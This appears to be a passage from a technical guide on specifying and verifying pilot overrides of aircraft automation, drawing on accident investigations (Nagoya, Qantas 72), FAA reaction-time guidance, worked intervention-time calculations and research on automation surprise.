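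On its website, IFALPA summarises the paper as demanding that pilots be able to override or disengage these systems "instantly". The paper doesn't use that word, and it gives no figures for time, force or number of steps. It also doesn't cover accidental use, independence or automatic re-engagement. It is a useful list of topics and a fair statement of what pilots want, but an applicant who copied it into a specification would still have to write most of the requirements.

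### China Airlines 140: the override that left the trim alone

China Airlines flight 140 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600R, had an override for pilots who pushed against the autopilot, and the override worked as its designers had intended.

An A300 is pitched up or down by two surfaces at its tail, the elevators and the horizontal stabiliser. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. The stabiliser tilts to trim the aircraft. Together the two surfaces have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a badly tilted stabiliser can overcome full elevator. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account of the accident, a push of more than 15 kg on the column disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in the landing mode or the go-around mode,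 which flies a climb away from an abandoned landing. In those two modes the pilot could override the autopilot's elevator commands, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser however hard the pilot pushed.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives the sequence, counted here from the first mistake:

- **0 seconds.** The first officer, flying the approach by hand at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggers the go-around lever. Thrust rises and the aircraft levels off above its descent path.
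- **13 seconds.** Both autopilots are now on, in go-around mode. The first officer keeps pushing the nose down, on the captain's instructions. Over about 18 seconds the autopilot tilts the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.
- **44 seconds.** The first officer disconnects the autopilots at about 700 feet. The stabiliser stays where it is. Two seconds later he reports that he still cannot push the nose down.
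- **52 seconds.** An automatic stall protection adds thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust pitches the nose up further.
- **58 seconds.** The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward. Soon afterwards he gives up the landing and applies go-around thrust. The aircraft climbs steeply to about 1,730 feet and stalls.
- **100 seconds.** The aircraft hits the ground.

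The disconnection at 44 seconds succeeded, and the button would have passed a rig test. But the pilots took over an aircraft they could not hold with the elevators alone. They could still have trimmed the stabiliser back, but the captain used the trim switch only intermittently, and the commission concluded that he did not know the stabiliser's position. A tone sounded when pilots moved the stabiliser with their own switches, but not when the autopilot moved it. The cockpit was dark, and the trim wheels turned silently, out of view of a pilot looking ahead.

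The number of steps also mattered. To leave go-around mode, the crew had to select both a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode; pressing the landing-mode button did not disengage it. The captain told the first officer to disengage the mode, then twice pointed out that it was still on.

According to the FAA, the designers had assumed that crews would not push for long against an engaged autopilot. Earlier incidents had given good reason to doubt this by 1994. An A300 crew had pushed against the autopilot in this way in 1985, and another had done so on approach to Helsinki in 1989. The NTSB (1994), the US accident investigator, described a similar case in a letter of recommendations to the FAA. An Airbus A310 had pitched up severely three times at Moscow in 1991. In June 1993, Airbus had offered a modification that made the 15 kg push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400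 feet. Airbus classed the change as recommended, and China Airlines postponed it. The operating manual warned of the danger, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that routine training gives crews only limited preparation for such situations, and recommended design changes as well.

The NTSB objected to the 400-foot limit because the stabiliser could still run to its stop below that height. It pointed out that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected at any height, and recommended the same for Airbus. But disconnecting an autopilot by force can also be dangerous. In 1996 an MD-11 descending on autopilot had a 2.3 g pitch upset after the captain asked for a slower descent. Four people were injured, and the NTSB called for autopilots that prevent upsets when a pilot moves the controls. A requirement for a force disconnect therefore needs to specify both the force that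 triggers it and a limit on the jolt that follows.

The FAA took up both points when it amended section 25.1329. The preamble, published in the Federal Register as *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), classed overpowering an engaged autopilot as a normal event. The manufacturer Dassault disagreed, stressing the pilot's responsibility to use the system properly. The FAA replied that pilots do not always disconnect first. They may overpower the autopilot to avoid traffic at once or to "assist" it when it seems slow, and the result has to be safe either way. The Nagoya accident supports the FAA's position, because Dassault's approach depends on crews following the manual when they are least likely to.

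### When the crew has no reason to intervene

Policy statement ANM-99-01 grew partly out of a 1991 incident. The crew of an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet noticed failure lights on the navigation system, checked their instruments, and found the aircraft in a steep right bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and came close to supersonic speed before they recovered, with no injuries. The investigation found that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew would barely feel it. Nothing in the FAA's account suggests that the autopilot disconnect was faulty, but the crew had no reason to use it until late in the upset.

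In that case the autopilot caused the problem, but the FAA also describes how an autopilot that is working properly can hide one. As ice builds up on an aircraft, the controls gradually lose their effect, and a pilot flying by hand might feel the change. The autopilot compensates until it has no control movement left, then disconnects. The crew suddenly has an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and handling badly.

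The FAA's remedy was to alert the crew before the handover, while they still have time to put their hands on the controls. It suggested measurable triggers, including low speed, excessive bank, being out of trim, and an autopilot near the limit of its authority. Some commenters expected frequent false alarms and objected that keeping a failed autopilot engaged while the alert sounded would make matters worse. The FAA answered that the early alert is for conditions that build up, and that the autopilot should still disconnect immediately, with no alert beforehand, when a fault requires it.

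The FAA's draft policy, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* (1999), proposed that pilots be able to disengage "at any time without unacceptable out-of-trim forces", except after extremely improbable failures. Commenters objected that this gave no credit for an out-of-trim warning and required more of the trim function than most autopilots could provide. The final text allows a significant disturbance in abnormal conditions if the crew can handle it without exceptional skill and within the force limits. The FAA also dropped the phrase "dangerous maneuver" after commenters said that nobody could define it explicitly. The draft's "at any time" was harder for manufacturers to meet, but it describes the Nagoya problem exactly, and an applicant can still adopt it voluntarily.

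### Qantas 72: a command from outside the autopilot

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the false values got through.

The flight control computers used the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, to keep the aircraft from stalling. They normally averaged two of the three readings. If one of those two jumped away from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked well for single spikes, but when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers pitched the nose down.

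The autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the first pitch-down, and the captain had been flying by hand since then, apart from 15 seconds on the second autopilot. When the aircraft pitched down, he immediately pulled back on the stick, almost to the stop according to AIN (2017), which interviewed him. The ATSB found that the aircraft did not respond to the input for about two seconds and then responded normally. It lost 690 feet. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the aircraft again did not respond for at least two seconds. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many because the first pitch-down threw them against the ceiling.

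A perfect autopilot disconnect would have made no difference, because the command came from a function underneath the autopilot. The override therefore has to cover every function that can move the control surfaces. Even a switch for the stall protection would not have prevented the first injuries, because the false command lasted less than two seconds and none of the earlier messages indicated a flight control problem.

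The accident also shows a problem with IFALPA's demand for an immediate undo. After the second pitch-down, the crew received a message that the flight controls had dropped to a mode without the protections. With an immediate undo, they might have reversed that change and restored the function that had just injured their passengers.

The ATSB classed the event as hazardous and considered the design within the permitted probability. One occurrence in 28 million flight hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the 10⁻⁷ allowed for a hazardous condition. The design met this limit even though the pilot had no override for two seconds at a time. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

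### Hard and soft envelope protection

Qantas 72 bears on an old dispute over whether envelope protection should have hard or soft limits. A pilot cannot use the controls to take the aircraft past a hard limit, but can exceed a soft one by pulling hard enough as the controls grow heavier. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners generally have hard limits and Boeing's have soft ones.

Hard limits help a pilot who has to act fast. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick fully back and hold it there while the computers keep the wing just short of a stall, without having to judge the margin while frightened. The FAA's special conditions for an aeroplane with such protection, printed in the Federal Register directly before the 2006 rule, require that the aircraft not behave in a way that would deter the pilot from holding the control against its stop.

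The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee everything. A pilot may reasonably prefer overstressing the airframe to hitting another aircraft, and a limit based on a faulty sensor reading will be wrong. IFALPA wants pilots to have full control "when desired", which implies soft limits or at least an off switch. However, soft limits also let a disoriented pilot override a correct limit.

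Qantas 72 is weaker evidence for soft limits than it seems. The false command lasted less than two seconds, so a pilot pulling harder to override it would probably have been too late to protect the people who hit the ceiling. A soft limit would help more against a false command that persisted. Accidents that hard limits prevent don't appear in investigation reports, so counting the accidents hard limits contribute to can't show whether soft limits are safer.

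The choice between a hard and a soft limit changes what the applicant has to prove. With a hard limit and no off switch, the crew cannot stop a false activation, so the safety analysis should give them no credit for doing so. If a false activation could be catastrophic, the sensors and software have to meet the 10⁻⁹ figure by themselves. With a soft limit, the applicant may claim some credit for the crew, but has to show that pilots know they can override the limit, are strong enough to do so, and will do so in time.

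### Partial and temporary interventions

An operator often wants only a small, short change. A remote pilot may need a drone to wait two minutes while a helicopter passes, without wanting to fly it by hand. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats such changes as a distinct kind of control, between leaving a system alone and shutting it down. The system stays active in the background and resumes afterwards.

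Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. The easiest is a pause, followed by taking over detailed control for a while and temporarily changing a threshold or rule, such as a drone's minimum height. The hardest interventions involve several processes that affect one another. A "hold" command is just a pause when someone supervises one drone. But when the same person supervises ten, holding one may block the landing site for another that is low on battery, which puts the command at the hardest level. A trial with one drone would therefore provide little evidence about how well a supervisor can use "hold" with ten.

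Automatic resumption is appropriate after a two-minute hold because the operator who orders the hold has agreed in advance that the system will resume. The rule against automatic re-engagement still applies when an operator disengages the system, since they may have decided that it is faulty. Herrmann defends automatic resumption with the example of truck drivers who switch off an emergency braking assistant near a motorway entrance and forget to switch it back on, which a timed pause would do for them. The requirement for the hold should still include a visible countdown, a warning before the aircraft moves again, a way to extend the hold, and a defined behaviour if the radio link drops during the hold.

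Herrmann derived the levels by reasoning, not from experiments, and knew of no complete interface of this kind to study. The levels help an applicant list the interventions a specification should cover, but they are not evidence that operators will use those interventions well.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

Suppose a draft specification for an airliner reads, "The crew shall be able to override the automatic landing system at any time." A verifiable version might look like the one below. Its numbers are illustrative, and the applicant would have to justify each one.

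| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. From engagement to touchdown, in every mode and with any single fault in the landing system, one press of either pilot's disconnect button removes its commands to the elevators and the stabiliser within 0.5 seconds. | Rig tests with injected faults |
| 2. A push or pull of more than 15 kg on either control column does the same, and disturbs the flight path only slightly. | Rig tests, then flight tests at safe heights |
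| 3. While the system is engaged, it keeps the stabiliser within the range in which a pilot can control pitch with one hand, within the legal force limits, even at full thrust. | Analysis of the worst loading, then flight tests at the edge of the range |
| 4. A sound and a display confirm the release within 1 second. If the system has not released, a different warning directs the pilot to a second disconnect with its own power supply and circuit. | Failure analysis and rig tests |
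| 5. The system stays off until a pilot re-engages it with a separate action. | Software review and rig tests |
| 6. Crews who do not expect the failure choose the right action and complete it while the aircraft can still recover. | Simulator trials |

The A300 at Nagoya would have failed the second and third requirements before simulator trials began. The sixth requirement is the hardest to meet, and crews may be unable to meet it close to the runway. In that case, the applicant would have to replace "at any time" with a minimum height and protect the aircraft below that height without relying on the crew.

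## Calculating whether there is time to intervene

An applicant can check on paper, before paying for simulator trials, whether crews could plausibly act while the aircraft can still recover. The check compares two intervals. Time available runs from the start of the failure to the last moment at which the right action still prevents harm. Time needed is how long the operator and the system take to get that action to the aircraft:

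time needed = detection + understanding + decision + action + transmission

The override passes if the time available is longer than the time needed. The aircraft's own recovery, such as the seconds and feet that a pull-up uses, is subtracted from the time available, so the applicant should not also count it as time needed.

| Term | What it covers | How the applicant obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the start of the failure until the operator notices it | Analysis or flight tests show when a cue appears, such as an alert or a jolt. Trials show how long people take to notice it |
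| Understanding | Working out what is wrong, well enough to act | Simulator trials with people who do not expect the failure |
| Decision | Choosing what to do | The same trials, usually as one figure with understanding, because an observer can't see where one ends and the other begins |
| Action | Reaching the control and completing every step | Timing in a mock-up of the cockpit or control station |
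| Transmission | Carrying the command to the control surfaces | Rig measurements. On board this takes a fraction of a second, but a remote pilot's radio link can add much more |

Complete trial runs give the best measure of the total time. Adding the average times for the five steps hides the runs in which a pilot is slow at several steps, as confused pilots often are. Adding the slowest times for each step gives too long a total, because few people are at their slowest in all five.

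### The delays that FAA guidance accepts

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular on ways to comply with section 25.1329, gives values for part of the time calculation for autopilot failures on airliners. It splits each test into the failure, the pilot's recognition of it, the reaction time and the recovery.

The recognition point is when a pilot with no view outside could be expected to see the need to act. In a hardover, the autopilot drives a control surface at full speed towards its limit. The FAA does not normally accept a recognition time of less than 1 second for a hardover, and movement of the control column does not count as a cue by itself. A slowover is a gentler failure that pilots typically notice on their instruments, and the applicant has to agree on the recognition criterion with the FAA. On an instrument landing approach, the criterion might be a deviation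 of one dot on the scale that shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path, or less than half a dot in smooth air.

The reaction time starts only after recognition:

| Phase of flight | Delay between recognition and the start of recovery |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring flight, such as turns | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

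A hardover therefore allows at least 4 seconds between the fault and the pilot's first corrective movement in cruise, and at least 2 seconds on approach.

The test pilot recognises the failure, deliberately waits for the stated delay and then recovers the aircraft, while instruments record its behaviour. The test shows whether the aircraft tolerates a delay of that length, but does not measure whether ordinary pilots would respond within it.

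### Where the 3 seconds came from

The figures are at least sixty years old. The FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965) said that past certification programmes had accepted 3 seconds, and cited no measurements. Engineers on those programmes had measured the delay from the moment an accelerometer or other instrument registered the aircraft's response. The circular measured it from the pilot's recognition instead, because pilots have no such instrument in normal operations. With that change, it called both delays reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. The 1968 edition repeated the argument almost word for word.

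Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, report two accounts of whether anyone had measured pilots first. Cooling and Herbers said in a 1983 law journal article that no studies supported either delay. The FAA's small-aircraft office suggested that the data came from a 1960s study of airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The dates make the second account less likely but don't rule it out. The FAA was already describing 3 seconds as established practice by October 1965, so the study would have to date from very early in the decade.

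The delays depend on the pilot monitoring the autopilot. The FAA explained in the Federal Register in 1999 that it had traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences, which reduce the crew's workload but leave them responsible for the flight path. A pilot monitoring an autopilot on that basis may well react a second after noticing a fault. Someone supervising six drones, or waiting for an AI system to raise an alert, is not monitoring in that way, so an applicant should not use the 1-second or 3-second delay for them. According to the 2014 circular, new kinds of function may need other assessment methods, which the applicant has to agree with the authority.

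*Pilot training requirements*, a section added to the U.S. Code in 2020, will also require applicants for new or amended airliner certificates to show that they used realistic pilot response times. Applicants must base these times on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of what human factors experts generally accept. The requirement takes effect the day after the FAA issues certain regulations under the same Act. Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. An applicant starting a programme now should ask the FAA what has taken effect and be ready to defend a 3-second assumption with data.

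### What pilots did in a simulator

Beringer and Harris, of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute, wanted to compare the official delays with what pilots do. They had private and professional pilots fly alone in a fixed simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a light single-engine aircraft. They told the pilots that the study was about using autopilots in routine flying. The autopilot then failed four times in about an hour. Twenty-nine pilots took part in the first study and 24 in the second.

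| Failure | Time from the failure to the pilot's response |
|---|---|
| Autopilot commands a roll at 6 degrees per second | Average 5.9 seconds among the 18 pilots who disconnected at once, longest 11.8. Ten others fought the autopilot first and averaged 26 |
| Roll motor runs to its stop, 12 to 15 degrees per second | Median 3.1 seconds to disconnect; almost 80 per cent within 5; longest 42.8 |
| Trim runs away nose-down | Median 6.1 seconds to a first action; 75 per cent within 10; 90 per cent within 15 |

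The first two failures were obvious, and the standard test allows a total of about 4 seconds for such failures. The median pilot met that limit for the violent roll, but the average pilot missed it for the milder one, even among those who disconnected the autopilot at once. Beringer and Harris concluded that the existing guidelines seemed adequate for failures that cause strong acceleration or call for a simple response, and recommended allowing longer delays for subtle failures.

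The runaway trim shows why the action term has to run until the effective action is complete. Most pilots pressed the disconnect button first, but only pulling a circuit breaker cured the fault, and the median time to do that was 16.1 seconds. Thirteen of the 24 pilots ended up close to the ground in a steep descent or above the aircraft's speed limit. (The simulated autopilot stayed engaged and hid the early part of the failure. The real model disconnects, though some others do not.)

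In the first study, about half the pilots had a trim failure during an approach and the rest during a climb. Average response times did not differ significantly between the two, and Beringer and Harris suggested that the FAA consider dropping the separate treatment of approaches. The evidence for this is weak, because a comparison of only 25 pilots with usable data, split between two phases, could easily miss a difference of a second or two. An applicant also can't apply these times to an airliner, which has two trained pilots and gives them motion cues that the simulator lacked. The results are more useful for showing how widely response times vary, which an average hides.

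### A worked example: 200 feet on approach

An aircraft is approaching a runway at 140 knots (236 feet per second) on the usual 3-degree path, sinking at 12.4 feet per second. At 200 feet, an autopilot fault steepens the path to 6 degrees, which doubles the sink rate to 24.8 feet per second.

To stop the sink, the pilot pulls up at 0.2 g, an upward acceleration of 6.44 feet per second squared. The height used is the sink rate squared, divided by twice the acceleration:

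24.8² ÷ (2 × 6.44) ≈ 48 feet

That leaves 152 feet, or about 6.1 seconds at 24.8 feet per second, to notice the fault and respond.

For the time needed, suppose that response times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. This shape suits response times because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, while a few people take very long. Let the median be 4 seconds and the geometric standard deviation 2. Half of operators then respond within 4 seconds, and about two thirds take between half and twice that, from 2 to 8 seconds. The share who act in time is

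Φ(ln(6.1 ÷ 4) ÷ ln 2) = Φ(0.62) ≈ 73 per cent

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 of 100 operators respond, is 4 × 2^1.645, or 12.5 seconds. By then the aircraft has been on the ground for more than 4 seconds.

An applicant who tested only the average response time would have passed this design. The average is 5.1 seconds, a full second under the limit, yet 27 of 100 operators act too late. One crew's fast response doesn't help another crew that responds too late, so even a small share of slow crews can cause accidents across a large fleet. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, US authorities concluded that 99 of 100 crews could react successfully within 10 seconds, but still projected up to 15 more fatal accidents if the fault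 went uncorrected.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The ground is flat and the air is still. The speed stays at 140 knots, measured over the ground.
- The path steepens instantly. A real aircraft takes a moment to pitch down, so this is slightly pessimistic.
- The pilot reaches 0.2 g instantly and holds it, with enough speed to avoid a stall. This is optimistic.
- The pilot's first action is the right one, and it removes or overpowers the fault completely. This is also optimistic.
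- The response time covers all five terms, from the start of the fault to the start of the pull-up.
- The median and the spread are illustrative. Beringer and Harris's runaway trim fits a spread of 2 well up to the 90th percentile, but not beyond. A lognormal curve with their median of 6.1 seconds has an average of 7.8, while their pilots averaged 12.2 because a few were extremely slow. The 12.5 seconds above may therefore be too low.
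- Harm means hitting the ground. A pilot who starts the pull-up at 6.1 seconds levels off with the wheels brushing the grass about 500 feet short of the runway.

Changing the last assumption has a large effect. The FAA's test method requires the aircraft to stay above an imaginary slope that, in the 1968 circular, starts 15 feet above the runway threshold and rises one foot for every 29 feet away from the runway. If the normal approach path crosses the threshold at 50 feet, the pull-up has to begin within about 3.9 seconds to keep the aircraft above that slope. Only 48 per cent of the operators in the example would start it in time. The slope includes a safety margin over obstacles, so an aircraft can cross it without crashing. Before calculating the time available, an applicant therefore has to decide which limit it is measured to.

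With the FAA's standard delays, the same aircraft passes under either limit. One dot on a typical landing display is about 0.35 degrees, which the aircraft reaches 1.7 seconds after the fault. With the 1-second reaction time added, the operator intervenes at 2.7 seconds and the aircraft levels off at about 85 feet. In the assumed distribution, only 29 per cent of operators would have responded within 2.7 seconds. If trials of a new design produced similar response times, the applicant could not honestly rely on the standard delays, even though the circular permits them.

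The 2014 circular gives fixed delays and no percentile, so an applicant who uses a distribution has to propose and defend one. Beringer and Harris suggested a delay long enough for at least 75 per cent of pilots. That would be an improvement on 29 per cent, but for a failure that kills everyone on board, it still leaves up to one crew in four without enough time.

### The same override in cruise

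Suppose the same autopilot, with the same disconnect button, develops a fault at 35,000 feet and lets the aircraft drift down at 500 feet per minute. The nearest danger is another aircraft 1,000 feet below. Levelling off gently takes about 20 feet, so the time available is just under two minutes.

The drift is too gentle for the crew to feel, so they depend on an alert to detect it. If the altitude alert sounds after a deviation of 300 feet, 36 seconds have passed and about 80 remain. Even if the crew's median response time were 20 seconds, five times that in the approach example, with the same spread, about 98 per cent would act in time. The same override therefore passes comfortably in cruise but fails at 200 feet, so a safety case needs a separate calculation for each phase of flight in which it relies on the crew.

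However, the phase of flight alone doesn't determine whether there is time to intervene. A violent pitch-down can injure passengers within two seconds at any height, as on Qantas 72. In cruise, the result also depends heavily on the alert. The 2014 circular lets applicants assume that the altitude alert reveals a slow vertical drift, but warns that a slow roll may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft also has a bank angle alert. An applicant who relies on an alert has to repeat the calculation without it to find out how serious losing it would be.

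### Giving the operator more time

When the test fails, the applicant can try to make people respond faster or give them more time. The table applies several changes to the 200-foot example, one at a time except in the last row.

| Change | Time available | Operators who act in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 seconds | 73% |
| Pull up at 0.5 g instead of 0.2 g | 7.3 seconds | 81% |
| An earlier alert saves every operator 2 seconds | 6.1 seconds, with 2 fewer needed | 85% |
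| Limit the autopilot's authority so that a fault steepens the path to only 4.5 degrees | 9.3 seconds | 89% |
| Halve every operator's response time | 6.1 seconds | 95% |
| Require pilots to disconnect the autopilot by 400 feet | 14.2 seconds | 97% |
| Limit the authority and disconnect by 400 feet | 20.1 seconds | 99% |

The harder pull-up is the least useful change. Applicants also cannot assume a pull-up any harder than this, because the FAA treats about 0.5 g as the maximum for the recovery when they calculate how low the autopilot may be used.

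Limiting the autopilot's authority means restricting how far or how fast it can move the controls. According to Beringer and Harris, an aircraft in a roll failure reaches a 60-degree bank in 4 seconds at 15 degrees per second, but takes 12 seconds at 5 degrees per second. In their first study, the slowest of the 18 pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once took 11.8 seconds, so the lower rate would have given all of them just enough time.

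Halving everyone's response time would also work, but it would be very hard to achieve because training has to reach every pilot and its effect fades. Pilots in the first study who had gone longer since their last autopilot failure tended to respond more slowly. A limit on the autopilot's authority is designed in once and applies on every flight, even with a tired or poorly trained crew. It is also easier to prove, because engineers can verify on a rig that the autopilot never moves the elevators beyond a set angle. Showing that 95 per cent of pilots respond within 6 seconds takes a large trial, and later changes in training could invalidate the result.

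Design changes also have drawbacks. An autopilot with little authority may be unable to hold the approach path in gusty wind. Earlier alerts bring more false alarms, which crews may learn to ignore. Disconnecting the autopilot at a greater height makes the pilot fly more of the approach by hand, which adds risk in poor visibility. A crew that cannot see the runway at 400 feet may also have to give up the landing. The applicant has to weigh these drawbacks against the risk from the fault, but can estimate most of them during design.

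FAA guidance already uses height to protect crews in this way. If an autopilot's failures can push the aircraft off its path, the minimum height for using it on some approaches without vertical guidance is typically 50 feet or twice the height lost in the worst failure, whichever is greater. For low-visibility operations, which need the autopilot closer to the ground than that rule might allow, manufacturers can use several autopilot channels at once. If one fails, the others largely cancel its effect, and the pilot has little or nothing to correct.

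## Judging whether the operator will notice and understand

The time calculation assumes that every operator eventually responds, but some miss or misread the fault until it is too late to save the aircraft. In the cruise example, about 98 per cent of crews acted in time. If one crew in ten saw the aircraft descending and assumed they had commanded the descent, that figure would drop to 88 per cent, and giving crews another minute would barely raise it. An applicant therefore has to show how many operators will notice and understand a failure, as well as how quickly. Most of the evidence comes from research on automation surprise.

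### How an automation surprise develops

When automation surprises a pilot, what the pilot expected it to do has usually differed for some time from what it was set to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, pieced together how this happens from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. The pilot may have made a wrong entry, or the automation may have changed mode by itself. The cockpit displays the new mode, but crews generally notice the mismatch only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, which may leave too little time to recover.

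According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise a pilot when three conditions coincide: it acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilot has gaps in understanding it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

All three appear in Sarter and Woods's account of a 1990 crash at Bangalore (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993). During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously entered, the selection also switched the automation to a mode called open descent. In this mode the engines go to idle, and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending as steeply as necessary. Pilots could also enter the mode by pulling either of two knobs. This pilot probably did not expect a mode change, so he had little reason to check for one. The crew discovered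 the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Nearly all the available time had passed before the crew detected the problem. A faster disconnect would not have helped, because they did not know they needed to intervene.

An accurate display can also give weak feedback if it is easy to misread. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit where pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle in the same window. Descents of 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost identical there, and the pilot has to check a separate indication to tell which one the automation will fly.

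### What pilots know about the modes

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the type in service, and six were finishing their training for it. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor introduced events and asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse in unusual situations:

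| Situation | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 13 did not realise that the autothrottle controlled the thrust; 4 responded completely correctly |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid traffic | Most knew only one of several ways; 14 believed in at least one inappropriate way |
| Losing the radio signal that marks the descent path | About half did not know what the automation would do; many had difficulty noticing the loss |
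| Predicting when the go-around mode would become available | 5 knew |

The first row matters because if a pilot pulls the thrust levers back below 64 knots without disengaging the autothrottle, the levers will move forward again. About 15 per cent of the pilots who made this mistake could correctly describe the active modes afterwards. These pilots had the knowledge but did not apply it, so a written exam would have overestimated their ability to intervene.

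The experimenters asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off and leave the approach mode instead of making them do it, so the results measure knowledge more than behaviour. They also come from one aircraft type more than thirty years ago. An applicant can't use 13 out of 20 as a failure rate for a new design. The contrast with the routine tasks is more useful because it means competent everyday use of the automation is poor evidence that a pilot can take over from it.

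One of the four pilots who answered correctly about the take-off said he was just trying to follow standard procedure and did not understand what the automation was doing. That helps a safety case, because if one simple action ends every fault of a certain kind, pilots need to know only when to use it. A training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". But the applicant has to show that clicking it off works in every case. At Nagoya, clicking it off left the stabiliser far out of trim, and it did not stop the runaway trim that Beringer and Harris studied. If the right action depends on the fault, the pilot has to diagnose the fault first, and the evidence has to cover that diagnosis.

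### Looking at the display without acting on it

Mumaw (2000) describes a later experiment in *What's it doing now?*, a Boeing presentation. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera system tracked their eyes. During the hour-long flight, the experimenters made false changes to the displayed mode and removed the descent-path indication on the approach.

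In a study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), pilots checked basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the automation's modes. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) discusses one result from that study. In cruise, the experimenters put the aircraft in a mode that would hold its altitude instead of starting the planned descent. Four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine others looked at the mode display but did nothing. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

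That leaves seven pilots who neither corrected the mode nor, apparently, looked at it. A brighter or better-placed display might have helped those seven. The nine who looked needed a display that told them what the mode would do, or a better understanding of the mode they saw. An applicant who responds to poor results by adding a flashing box may be solving the smaller problem. (A late descent is usually harmless, and pilots might react more strongly to a mode that threatened the aircraft, so the 16 out of 20 is not an estimate for dangerous failures either.)

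Mumaw and Billman warn against using eye-tracking alone as evidence of awareness, because a pilot can look at an instrument while attending to something else. People also overlook what they do not expect, even when they look straight at it. Before the Spanair 5022 accident, the crew visually checked the flaps and did not see that the setting was wrong. Audible alerts do not guarantee awareness either. In several accidents, disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while a voice called "terrain, terrain", in some cases for as long as 10 seconds.

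They regard the pilot's control actions as probably the best measure, since a correct action suggests that the pilot noticed, understood and decided. They would also look at what pilots say to each other during the flight, ask them about the current state of the aircraft, and check what they know about the modes. Together, these measures can show where a failure happened, for example by distinguishing a pilot who can name the mode but not predict its effect from one who never saw the mode change.

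### Whether a second pilot helps

Applicants may want to claim that one pilot will catch what the other misses. If 80 per cent of pilots miss a mode change and the two pilots in a crew miss it independently, both will miss it in 64 per cent of crews. If both neglect the same display at the same time, that figure will be close to 80 per cent.

Jarvis, in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found signs of the less favourable pattern. He measured how long each pilot looked at the main instruments while the aircraft manoeuvred before its final approach. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot's average time on the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, dropped from 212.8 to 47.8 seconds. The monitoring pilot also looked at it less, 39.8 seconds instead of 58.5, and so did not make up for the drop. Both spent more time on the navigation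 display. Jarvis suggests that accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring may result from this parallel monitoring.

Looking times are a good reason not to multiply the two pilots' individual miss rates, though they can't show how often both pilots would miss a particular fault. The applicant should test whole crews and count those in which neither pilot noticed the fault.

### Why monitoring fails

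Vigilance experiments described in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens there. Mumaw and Billman write that performance can decline within 15 minutes. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants but also drew on flight decks, concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, which raises the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails.

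Bainbridge also points out that an operator who controls a process by hand builds up a picture of what it has been doing and is about to do. Plant operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before taking over so that they could form this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, as with the iced-up aircraft in the FAA's autopilot policy. Her remedy was that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

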